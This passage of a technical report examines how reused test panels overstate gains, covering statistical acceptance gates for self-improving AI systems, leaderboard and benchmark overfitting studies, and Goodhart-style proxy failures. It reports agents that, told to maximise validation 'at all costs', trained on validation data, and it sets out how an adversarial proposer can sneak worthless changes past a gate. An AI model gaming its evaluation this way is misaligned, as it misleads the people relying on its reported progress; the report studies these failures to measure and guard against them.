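In round 200, with α = 0.05, three earlier promotions, eight candidates and a disagreement rate of 0.1, w is 1/40,200, v is 1/20, C(199, 3) is 1,293,699 and K⁴ is 4,096. The level δ is therefore 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and ln(2/δ) is 39.7. The smallest detectable gain with 2,000 cases is √(0.2 × 39.7/2,000), or 6.3 points, and with 10,000 cases it is 2.8 points.

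A candidate with 113 wins and 87 losses would pass a single test at the 5% level, but in round 200 it needs about 160 wins and 40 losses.

The requirement depends heavily on how often the payer uses the panel. If the payer uses other data to pick one candidate before each test, K is 1 and t needs to count only the tests on the panel.

| Situation | Error level | Detectable gain, 2,000 cases | Detectable gain, 10,000 cases |
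|---|---|---|---|
| First test, 8 candidates | 0.0016 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 200th test, 3 promotions, 8 candidates | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 200th test, 3 promotions, 1 candidate | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 4th test, 3 promotions, 1 candidate | 0.00013 | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |

Going from eight candidates to one helps a little. Going from 200 tests to four halves the detectable gain.

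### Two lower bounds on total progress

The payer will usually also want to know how much the system has improved so far. REUSE provides two lower bounds on this improvement, both computed from the stored panel results.

The running bound starts at zero. At each promotion, the payer computes a lower confidence limit for that step's gain and adds it if it is positive. For a measured gain z̄, the basic limit is

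z̄ − [2L/(3n) + √((2L/(3n))² + 2vL/n)]

where L is the logarithm of 2 divided by the error level for the limit, and v is an upper estimate of the average squared difference, which for pass/fail cases is close to the disagreement rate. The main part of the margin, √(2vL/n), is about as large as the smallest detectable gain. A change that barely passes the test therefore adds almost nothing to the running bound.

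The direct bound compares the current system with the first one on the same panel and subtracts a single margin. Suppose three promotions each have a measured gain of 3 points and a margin of 2. The running bound is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The first and last systems differ by 9 measured points, so even if their margin is 3 because they disagree more often, the direct bound is 9 − 3 = 6. The direct bound needs its own error allowance. If that is also 5%, both bounds hold together with probability at least 90%.

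In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the direct bound was larger than the running bound in all 60 runs. With 2,000 cases, the average true gain was 7.0 points, the direct bound 3.1 and the running bound 0.9. With 10,000 cases, the figures were 7.2, 5.3 and 2.7. The direct bound serves the same purpose as subtracting 2Δ from the total reward, but pairing and restricted feedback reduce the deduction from 10.5 points to about 4.

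### The Covertype experiment

The task was to predict from terrain and soil measurements whether a patch of forest has one particular type of cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a standard classification program. Sun and colleagues ran every acceptance rule with 30 random seeds and estimated true gains on 50,000 cases that no rule could use. The optimism gap in the table is the average reward excess, calculated as the final gain on the panel minus the gain on those 50,000 cases.

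| Rule (panel of 2,000) | True gain (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K: accept the largest panel gain | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni: test each at 5%/1,600 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

Under best-of-K selection, 75 promotions, nearly one in five, were false, but the total was still accurate to within half a point. The false promotions therefore mattered little to a payer interested only in the total, but they misled one who relied on each accepted change. For 1,600 fixed systems, 2Δ allows a gap of 10.5 points, which is about 24 times the observed gap and more than the entire gain. Strictly, the formula doesn't apply to these runs, because the proposer saw panel scores.

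The false promotions did no lasting damage to accuracy. Best-of-K selection and REUSE finished 0.02 points apart, with a standard error of 0.25. The worst single promotion under best-of-K lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and later changes made up for it. Whether a promotion was false is sometimes uncertain, since even 50,000 cases leave a standard error of about 0.14 points when two systems disagree on a tenth of them. The finding that REUSE made no false promotions doesn't depend on these uncertain cases, because its smallest promotion with the 2,000-case panel gained 1.20 points.

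Much of REUSE's lead over the Bonferroni rule seems to come from testing rarely and submitting larger changes. The Bonferroni rule tested all eight candidates in every round, and in ten of the 30 runs it accepted nothing. The main version of REUSE let the proposer build up a draft on 20,000 development cases, and in a follow-up with ten new seeds it used the panel only about four times per run. At a fourth test after three promotions, its sign test has a level of 0.00006, twice as lenient as Bonferroni's 0.00003. In a variant that tested one candidate in every round, REUSE still made no false promotions, but it made only 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 cases and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 for the Bonferroni rule.

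A larger panel also removed most of the difference. With 10,000 cases, the Bonferroni rule gained 6.90 points and REUSE gained 7.19. Neither made a false promotion, while best-of-K selection still made 71.

The best evidence that the panel test itself matters comes from a run with a deliberately weak screen of 500 development cases. REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no true gain. When Sun and colleagues removed the test and promoted every submission, they got six false promotions in ten runs.

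These results come from one classification task with a small set of possible changes. Sun and colleagues also wrote simplified versions of the rival methods, so the table compares acceptance rules under one set-up and doesn't rank the published systems.

### How fast the threshold must rise

REUSE requires stronger evidence as tests and promotions accumulate. Sun and colleagues prove that some such increase is unavoidable for rules that promote a candidate when its measured gain exceeds a threshold number of standard errors. They construct proposers that see only the promotion decisions and still defeat any threshold that rises too slowly.

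Before the first promotion, the proposer can submit candidates that are exactly as good as the current system, each with its own random quirk. Among t · K such candidates, the luckiest will appear about √(2 · ln(tK)) standard errors better than the current system, which is 3.8 for 1,600 candidates. If the threshold stays clearly below √(2 · ln(tK)), a false promotion becomes almost certain as the number of candidates grows.

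After that, the proposer can attach each quirk to a small real improvement, sized so that the candidate passes only if the panel happens to favour the quirk. Each promoted candidate is a real improvement, but its promotion also reveals a favoured quirk. After P promotions, the proposer combines the P quirks in one candidate with no real gain. The combined apparent gain grows in proportion to P, while its standard error grows only with √P, so the combination looks √P times as significant as a single quirk. This is the same method as the majority vote among lucky guessers, using only accept-or-reject answers.

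To resist this, the threshold must rise to about √(2P · ln(Kt/P)) standard errors, and REUSE's threshold grows at the same rate to first order. The proof covers large panels and scores that can take more than two values, so it leaves open whether some other pass/fail rule could work with a lower threshold.

### Gates that rely on fresh cases

The alternative is to test each candidate on cases that played no part in its creation. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The payer freezes the candidate, assigns the k-th test a significance level α_k, and only then draws the confirmation cases. If the levels add up to at most δ, for example with α_k = δ/(k(k+1)), the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement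 is at most δ.

Tests on fresh cases need no allowance for histories, because those cases can't have shaped the candidate. By the approximation used above, the 200th test on 2,000 fresh cases detects a gain of 3.7 points, compared with 5.6 for one candidate on a reused panel of that size. But 200 such tests use up 400,000 cases. If the payer instead kept all 400,000 as one panel and released only decisions, the 200th test after three promotions would detect a gain of 0.4 points. Every test would then have to score 400,000 cases, so reuse makes sense when labelled cases are scarce and running the system takes little computation.

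In a demonstration on image recognition, Wu and colleagues drew 25,000 cases at random from a fixed pool for each test. The first candidate had gained 11.7 points on development data, and the test confirmed a gain of 11.9. The second had gained 0.4 points on development data but failed the test, winning 401 disagreements and losing 405. Because the pool was fixed, these tests certify improvement only on that pool, which is a panel in this report's terms. Extending the result to the audit distribution still needs a separate argument.

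Their simulations also compared running each test at the 5% level with using a shared error budget, which gives a guarantee for the whole run. In four synthetic settings, between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs had at least one false promotion at the 5% level, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the shared budget. The shared budget led to lower final performance and more evaluations in all four settings. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones.

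*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) leaves out the shared budget and treats the comparison as a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and, at each disagreement, multiplies it by 1.5 if the candidate wins and by 0.5 if it loses. It accepts the candidate when wealth reaches 20, so eight straight wins are enough. If the candidate is no better, wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test is called anytime-valid because this bound holds no matter when the gate stops.

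With these stakes, wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. When systems disagree on 10% of cases, a candidate with a true gain below 2.6 points will usually fail, even with a larger panel. Mixing several bet sizes, as Wu and colleagues do in one of their experiments, reduces the problem.

In ZayxShawn's tests, small language models revised their own prompts using 40 reused problems. When no large gain was available, accepting every change that raised the score led to 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were classed as false in a check on 120 other problems. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. However, its 5% limit on the chance of a false acceptance applies to each candidate separately, so 200 worthless candidates could lead to up to ten false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reusing the problems as an empirical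 question.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on the gate by Wu and colleagues and adds a correction for agents whose changes alter the data they later face. He conjectures that the guarantees still hold in this feedback loop but doesn't prove it. He left this gate out of his live coding experiments because it took too long, so the four or five extra tasks solved out of 52 aren't evidence for it.

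Sun and colleagues object that these methods assume the candidates are independent of the test data, and that sealing an audit or restricting feedback doesn't account for what the decisions themselves reveal. They are right about PACE on a reused panel, as ZayxShawn concedes. Wu and colleagues now state that their method needs valid confirmation data, so the objection applies to it only if someone reuses a panel against their instructions, as the Covertype experiment did with its Bonferroni rule. The objection doesn't apply to Mittal and Gupta's theorem, because its Δ covers every system the learner could reach.

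### Limiting the share of bad changes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a gate that limits the expected share of accepted changes that lose at least a tolerated amount ε. This is a weaker goal than a run without errors. Each acceptance increases the error allowance for later tests, so the gate doesn't keep getting stricter during a productive run. Across three benchmarks and two models, 3% of the changes TRUST accepted failed to improve the system, compared with 46% when any change with a higher score was accepted. Final gains were also higher than with the stricter gates.

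TRUST reuses its cases and corrects for this by applying a stricter standard to cases it has used before. Gao and colleagues assume that the correction is large enough, whereas REUSE derives its correction from the number of possible histories. The tolerance ε can also let small losses add up. If ε is 1 point, 20 accepted changes that each lose 0.9 points would lose 18 points in total, yet none would count as an error. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on updates to medical software, where this slow decline is called bio-creep.

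### Capping the capacity of the model

Unlike these gates, the Two-Gate rule of Wang and colleagues limits what kind of model the learner may become. It accepts a change only if the loss on a separate validation sample falls by more than a margin τ and the capacity of the new model class stays below a cap that depends on the number of training examples m.

If τ is at least twice the largest validation error, every accepted change is a true improvement, by the same argument as for 2Δ. The cap on capacity preserves the ability to learn. Wang and colleagues prove that the final model's true loss is close to the best its final class could achieve, with a gap that shrinks roughly as √(capacity/m). With 10,000 training examples and a capacity of 100, the square root is 0.1. If the learner enlarges its class until the capacity is also 10,000, the square root is 1 and the bound is uninformative.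 The validation gate could still block harmful changes, but nothing would ensure that training finds good ones.

The cap has to apply to the union of all reachable classes, not to each class separately. A class with a single classifier has zero capacity, but a learner that can move to any such class can reach every classifier. So if an agent rewrites its own code, someone has to fix the set of permitted designs before the run starts.

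## Overstatement observed on leaderboards and in agent searches

In the Covertype experiment, even best-of-K selection overstated the total gain by less than half a point, far less than 2Δ allowed. Gaps have been similarly small on panels that people reused far more heavily, including public leaderboards with tens of thousands of submissions. Most of the large gaps come from small panels or from learners that could train on the panel.

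### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test set into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for every case without knowing which part it belongs to. During the competition they see only their public scores, and the private scores decide the final ranking. The public part is therefore a reused panel, and the private part supplies fresh cases for checking the public scores.

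Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, private accuracy rose almost in step with public accuracy. In the remaining competition, the organisers confirmed that the public and private test data came from different distributions.

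Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10%. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, this group's public accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher than its private accuracy. With 59,657 public and 139,199 private cases, that gap is about four standard errors for a single model, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

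The finite-class formula gives Δ = 1.1 points for a fixed list of 24,532 models on that panel. But the list wasn't fixed, because entrants saw their scores and adapted to them. Allowing for just one bit of feedback per score raises Δ to 38 points. The observed overstatement was close to the bound for a fixed list and far below the bound that accounts for adaptation.

Because the private score decides who wins, Kaggle entrants have a reason to avoid overfitting that a learner rewarded on the panel does not. Some entrants chase the public score anyway. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a particle-physics contest that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, led the public ranking, and finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows more competitions with large differences between public and private scores, but it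 picked them for those differences, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

Most benchmarks have no private part, so checking them requires collecting new cases, which may differ from the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, when they rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for about ten years. They returned to the original image sources and repeated the labelling process to create new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

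Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. For any one model, the drop has three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = error of the old panel + change of distribution + sampling error of the new panel

Adaptive reuse can inflate only the old panel's error. Sampling error on 10,000 new images is at most about 1 point at 95% confidence, far too little to explain the drop. That leaves reuse and the change of distribution, whose effects we can't separate with results from a single model.

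Recht and colleagues separated the possible causes of the accuracy drop by comparing many models. Later models came after more years of tuning on the same test set, so they should have lost more accuracy on the new images if reuse were the main cause, but they lost less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap between them grew from 26.4 points on the old images to 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the models, each additional point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

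This is good evidence that the progress was real, but it doesn't rule out an effect from reuse. Harder images can widen the accuracy gaps between models, which could hide a small amount of overfitting. The new images seem to have been harder, since Recht and colleagues almost recovered the original ImageNet accuracies when they used only the easiest candidates.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains how this can happen despite careful matching. Recht and colleagues matched new images to old ones by the share of human raters who agreed with the label. The measured share is imprecise because the number of raters is finite, so some unclear images get a high share by luck. If the new pool contains more unclear images than the old one, the two sets can match on the measured share even though the new images are harder.

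### Research agents with a validation set

An AI agent can run hundreds of experiments against one panel without tiring, so it might overfit more than people do. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with agents based on Claude Opus. The agents wrote training code for eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and received a validation score for each model they trained. They made up to several hundred attempts per task, and the validation scores stayed close to the scores on holdout data that the agents never saw.

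In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the best one so far, a one-bit version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder. On all eight tasks, final holdout performance was at least as good as when the agents saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, the gap between validation and holdout accuracy was between 0 and 1.9 points.

The one-bit rule also gives a usable guarantee. If the panel can affect the final model only through the choice among M descriptions that someone could have listed in advance, the finite-class formula applies with M in place of N, and the error in panel accuracy is at most

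√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 tests and seven records. The first model always sets a record, and the positions of the other six records among the remaining 49 tests determine the seventh, so it has C(49, 6), or about 14 million, possibilities. Dividing the 5% failure probability equally among the seven records gives δ = 0.05/7. With 5,000 validation cases, the error is at most 4.7 points.

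The same calculation gives 2.4 points for the first model, since M is 1. Anyone who rewards the gain from the first record to the seventh therefore has a budget of 7.1 points. For models whose accuracy is far from 50%, a sharper inequality can cut the error bound by up to half. On CIFAR-10, where the final model scored about 94%, it reduces the bound from 4.7 points to 2.5.

These small gaps measure only the overfitting that the agents added. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the validation and holdout cases are two halves of the standard evaluation set. If years of published research had overfitted that set, methods borrowed from the literature would score too high on both halves, and comparing the halves wouldn't reveal it. One of the eight tasks used newly generated synthetic data, which avoids this problem.

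The agents behaved very differently when Bertran and colleagues let them read the validation cases and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. They trained on the validation data, and in 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Some tasks also had smaller panels or added label noise, but for three tasks only the instructions and access to the validation cases changed.

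### The winner's curse in choosing prompts

Overstatement can also arise at the last step, when someone tests several finished prompts on the same questions and reports the highest score. This is the winner's curse, as in the example of 1,000 random guessers. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, using prompts found automatically by random search and by a program called DSPy.

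Zhang and colleagues report that the winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average. Most of this gap probably comes from their reference value rather than from luck. That value is for a system that picks prompts at random, only slightly favoring better ones. A prompt with 40% accuracy gets 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. The best prompt should beat such a system even on fresh questions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes error with differences between selection rules.

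Another of their methods estimates the luck better. It repeatedly picks the winner using half of the questions, scores that winner on the other half, and averages the results. The last column below shows the winner's score on the full set minus this held-out average.

| Questions and search method | Winner on same questions, points above reference | Winner on held-out questions, points above reference | Difference |
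|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

By this estimate, luck added a little under 1 point. The estimate may be slightly too high, because picking a winner on half the questions sometimes selects a worse prompt. An error of 1 point matters when the decision is close. For one model, the default prompt scored 25.5% and the winning prompt 25.7%, which isn't enough to justify a switch.

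### Searching for better harnesses

A harness is everything that surrounds a language model in an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and control code. Some recent methods search automatically for a better harness, and their reported results come from the same tasks that guided the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method with three language models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

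When the search used all 89 tasks, the average success rate on those tasks rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. A second search used 45 tasks for training and 10 for choosing the harness. On the remaining 34 tasks, the average was 63.2% both before and after that search.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting, but the sample is too small to show that. If a new harness changes the outcome on a tenth of 34 tasks, the standard error of the change in score is 5.4 points for one run. Averaging two runs of three models reduces it somewhat, but the test could easily have missed a real gain of 2 points. The result does show that the original gain is weak evidence of a better harness.

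Extra attempts can cause a bigger overstatement. With the original harness, running each task five times and keeping any attempt that passed the benchmark's tests raised the score from 67.6% to 82.0%. The agent hadn't improved, and the method won't work on new tasks unless they come with tests. When the models had to choose among their five attempts without tests, the score rose only from 68.2% to 72.3%.

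Sometimes the tasks used in the search are the goal. Wang and colleagues also let agents adapt their harness separately to each of 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to work out the rules. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. If someone only wants the agent to play these 25 games well, the games are the whole audit distribution and there is no sampling error. The result is an overstatement only if someone treats it as progress on games in general.

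### Why the gaps are often small

One reason is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that image classifiers agree much more than their accuracy would suggest, and that this similarity allows a test set to be reused more times before models overfit to it. When similar models are compared, the panel's errors largely cancel, as in a paired comparison.

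If 1,000 fixed models each disagree with the starting model on at most 5% of cases, then with a panel of 10,000 cases, a bound that uses this similarity limits the error in any measured gain to about 1.1 points at 95% confidence, while 2Δ is 4.6 points. Similar models can still make progress, since two models that agree on 85% of cases can differ in accuracy by as much as 15 points.

Another explanation is that successful methods have short descriptions. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. They measure a model's description length by how much this referee would need to be told to reproduce the model. Knowledge from before the test set existed doesn't count towards the length, because it can't contain information about the test cases.

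Bertran and colleagues tested this idea by having one agent summarise a successful training method in 32 tokens and a fresh agent try to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Fresh agents given an empty summary only matched the original agents' first models, so the summaries did carry useful information.

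The description-length bound is still fairly loose for such a summary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 32-token limit and 50,000 validation cases, it allows an error of 6 points. It also covers only the reproduced model, not the original. Unlike Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee, an agent trained in the 2020s already knows which methods did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a phrase as short as "use the standard settings" can carry information about the test set.

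A third explanation is that most people don't search for noise. The attacker in Mittal and Gupta's scalar-feedback experiment used each score to look for random advantages on the panel, whereas researchers usually try a new architecture because they have some reason to expect it to work. Bertran and colleagues cite Zrnic and Hardt (2019), who formalise this with "natural analysts", whose choices follow habits such as relying on recent results. They also cite Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), who show that reuse does less damage when each question has many possible answers.

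### When a panel becomes unreliable

None of these explanations helps much when the panel is very small. Among the outliers Roelofs and colleagues found, one had a public test set of 90 cases and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so a model that works well for those seven people may not work well for anyone else, and adding more recordings of them wouldn't fix this.

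The ARC Prize, a contest to solve abstract puzzles, had a private set of 100 tasks. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on that set, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and had acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even for a list of 10,000 systems fixed in advance, the finite-class formula gives Δ = 25 points. The scores may have been off by less, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out an error that large.

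Limiting feedback doesn't fully solve the problem on a small panel. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness of the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

Automatic tuning also makes it easier to fit noise unintentionally. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) of programs that choose training settings by validation score. Overfitting was common and usually mild, but sometimes the program chose settings worse than the defaults. A learner with direct access to the panel can overfit far more severely, as the agents that trained on validation data did.

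Worst-case budgets therefore poorly predict the overstatement in an ordinary search. But the overstatement of about 1 point seen on Kaggle can't replace the budget, because it depends on how people searched, and a learner trained on reward may search very differently.

### Measuring the overstatement in a finished run

A reserved panel of fresh cases also lets the payer estimate how much a finished run was overstated:

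estimated excess = gain on the panel − gain on the fresh cases

Suppose the measured gain is 8 points on the panel and 6 points on 2,000 fresh cases, so the estimated excess is 2 points. If the two systems disagree on 20% of cases, the standard error of the fresh gain is √(0.2/2,000), or 1 point, so the true excess could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 4 points. Narrowing that range to half a point either side of the estimate would take about 32,000 fresh cases.

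If the payer reserved no cases and must collect new ones after the run, they should also score several older systems on both the original and the new cases, as Recht and colleagues did. A similar drop for all the systems suggests that the new cases are harder, while a much larger drop for the new system suggests overfitting.

In some fields, even careful data collection can't keep the distribution fixed. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that do quantitative financial research, describes a gap between training and test scores that forms as the agents revise their work. Markets can change between the training and test periods, so reuse may explain only part of the gap.

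A payer with no fresh cases can try the reproduction test. They give a new agent the training data and a short description of the method, but no access to the panel, and compare its panel score with the original score. In the experiment where agents could read the validation cases, this test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. Those agents overfitted by training on the panel, which the test detects easily, so it may miss subtler overfitting.

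## Proxy failures inside and outside the budget

Fresh cases can show how far a panel overstated improvement on the audit distribution. They can't show whether that improvement was the one people wanted, because a fresh exam question is still an exam question. The full overstatement is a sum:

total reward − improvement in what people want = reward excess + audit-goal gap

The false-positive budget caps the reward excess but not the audit-goal gap, which is the improvement on the audit distribution minus the improvement in what people want.

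### A small excess and a large gap

Suppose a hospital wants a model that answers patients' questions. Few such questions come with reliable answers, so the hospital uses medical exam questions as its audit distribution and draws a panel of 10,000. Training produces these results, in percent correct:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of exam questions | 70 | 82 | 12 |
| All exam questions (audit distribution) | 70 | 81 | 11 |
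| Patients' questions (the goal) | 60 | 62 | 2 |

The measured gain is 10 points larger than the gain for patients. Of these, 1 point is reward excess and 9 are audit-goal gap. If the models came from a list of 1,000 fixed in advance, the finite-class formula gives a budget of 4.6 points at 95% confidence. The hospital can therefore correctly conclude that accuracy on exam questions rose by at least 7.4 points. A panel of a million exam questions would cut the budget to 0.46 points, but the audit-goal gap would still be 9 points.

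The audit-goal gap can come from the cases or from the scoring. Patients describe their symptoms more vaguely than exam questions do, and they need an explanation they can follow, which exams don't score. Scoring alone can produce the gap. The model that earned 1.12 bits by lowering its stated confidence had no reward excess, but all 1.12 bits are audit-goal gap for someone who uses only its top answer.

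The gap can also be negative, if patients benefit more than the exam results suggest. For many goals, nobody has a measure in the same units as the audit, so the gap exists but can't be quantified.

### The original statements of the law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his sentence in full. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social indicators. He wrote that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

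Both statements cover more proxy failures than the budget does. A tutor whose pay depends on exam results could leak the questions on this year's paper, which would produce reward excess. The tutor could instead teach tricks that work on every paper of that type. This would produce no excess, because the pupils really would get better at such exams, but they may know no more of the subject. Neither statement specifies how large the effect will be.

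Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure by mechanism: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They acknowledge that these categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed and that several kinds often occur together.

### Regressional failure

In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. Anyone who selects for a high proxy value also selects for high noise, so the goal tends to be lower than the proxy suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental kind of proxy failure, because it happens with every inexact measure.

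An audit has two sources of such noise. The panel differs from the audit distribution because it is a finite sample, and the budget covers that difference. The audit distribution also differs from the goal, and adding cases to the panel doesn't reduce that difference. Suppose a payer compares many candidate models whose true gains for patients are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their gains on exam questions equal these true gains plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation. A candidate that gains 6 points on the exam then has an expected gain of only 3 points for patients. With a huge panel, the budget would be close to zero, and the other 3 points would all be audit-goal gap.

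The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. If that is right, the budget arguably covers only the part of the problem that Goodhart didn't have in mind. But sampling noise can cause serious failures when a learner can train against it. In Mittal and Gupta's memorisation test, it produced an excess of 3.88 nats on a panel of 24 cases while true performance got worse, which looks a lot like the collapse of a regularity under pressure that Goodhart's law describes.

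### Extremal failure

A relationship that holds for ordinary values of the proxy may not hold for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. The fitted relationship may be too simple, so that the terms it leaves out become important at the extremes, or the relationship itself may change. For example, an anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the link between measured wind speed and damage is different above that point.

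The budget covers extreme models within the reachable class, but not extreme circumstances outside the audit. Once the hospital's model handles routine questions well, staff may start giving it emergencies. Its accuracy on exam questions is still 81%, as the audit indicates, but it now receives questions unlike those on the exam. Because the model's success changed which questions it receives, even an audit distribution that matched patients' questions at the start can stop matching them.

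### Causal failure

The first two kinds of failure require only selection among existing options. Causal failure arises when an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who chooses a windmill site using a model of local wind speeds, then builds so many windmills there that the wind slows and the model no longer applies, even if it was accurate before.

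Training is an intervention in this sense. Exam accuracy and usefulness to patients may be correlated across existing models because both depend on medical knowledge. But training that rewards exam accuracy can raise it in other ways, for example by teaching a model to rule out implausible options by their wording. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skill, which makes scores on two tests less correlated. The 2Δ theorem holds regardless of how the learner improved, so it can't distinguish improvement through knowledge from improvement through test technique.

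A fixed audit distribution blocks one causal route, because the learner can't raise its reward by changing the data. Another causal case is a teacher who changes the grades. The definition of a sealed audit rules this out by assumption.

### Adversarial failure

Here another agent, with different aims, exploits the measure. In the best-known story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. (Manheim and Garrabrant are careful to call the story "supposed".)

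The cobra reward is also a case of clipping. The authorities paid when someone killed a cobra and lowered the number of living ones, but deducted nothing when someone bred a cobra and raised it. If they had been able to pay for the net fall in the number of living cobras, breeding and killing one would have earned nothing. So whether the theorem covers a failure can depend on what someone chose to measure.

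Sealing rules out attacks on the panel by assumption, but it doesn't rule out attacks that exploit the audit-goal gap. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's models shows how such an attack could work. In the model, the regulator's metric is its goal plus an irrelevant quantity X. An agent that knows this can propose candidates in which a high X goes together with the agent's own aim. The regulator picks the candidate with the best metric, which tends to have a high X and therefore to serve the agent's aim. In the hospital's case, a supplier could do this knowing only that the audit uses exam questions, without ever seeing the panel.

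*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The criticism is fair when judging an audit, because stealing test cases and tailoring a product to the exam format are both adversarial, but a better seal could prevent only the theft.

### Effort moves towards what the audit scores

The four kinds show how an audit-goal gap can arise but not which way it is likely to go. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure. An AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N aspects of quality, of which the evaluation covers only K. With w for the value that people place on an aspect and r for the weight it has in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the aspect were worth

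λ · r + (1 − λ) · w if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ) · w if it doesn't

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered aspect, and that total value is always below the best possible.

For example, suppose an agent splits 100 units of effort between accuracy, which the audit scores, and clarity, which it doesn't. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. People value both equally, so w = 1 for each, and the ideal split is 50/50. If r is also 1 and λ is one half, accuracy gets a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0.5, so the agent splits its effort 80/20.

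| | Ideal split | Agent's split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (scored) | 7.07 | 8.94 | +1.87 |
| Clarity (unscored) | 7.07 | 4.47 | −2.60 |
| Total value | 14.14 | 13.42 | −0.73 |

A perfect audit of accuracy would show an improvement of 1.87 when moving from the ideal split to the agent's split. The reward excess would be zero even though people would be worse off.

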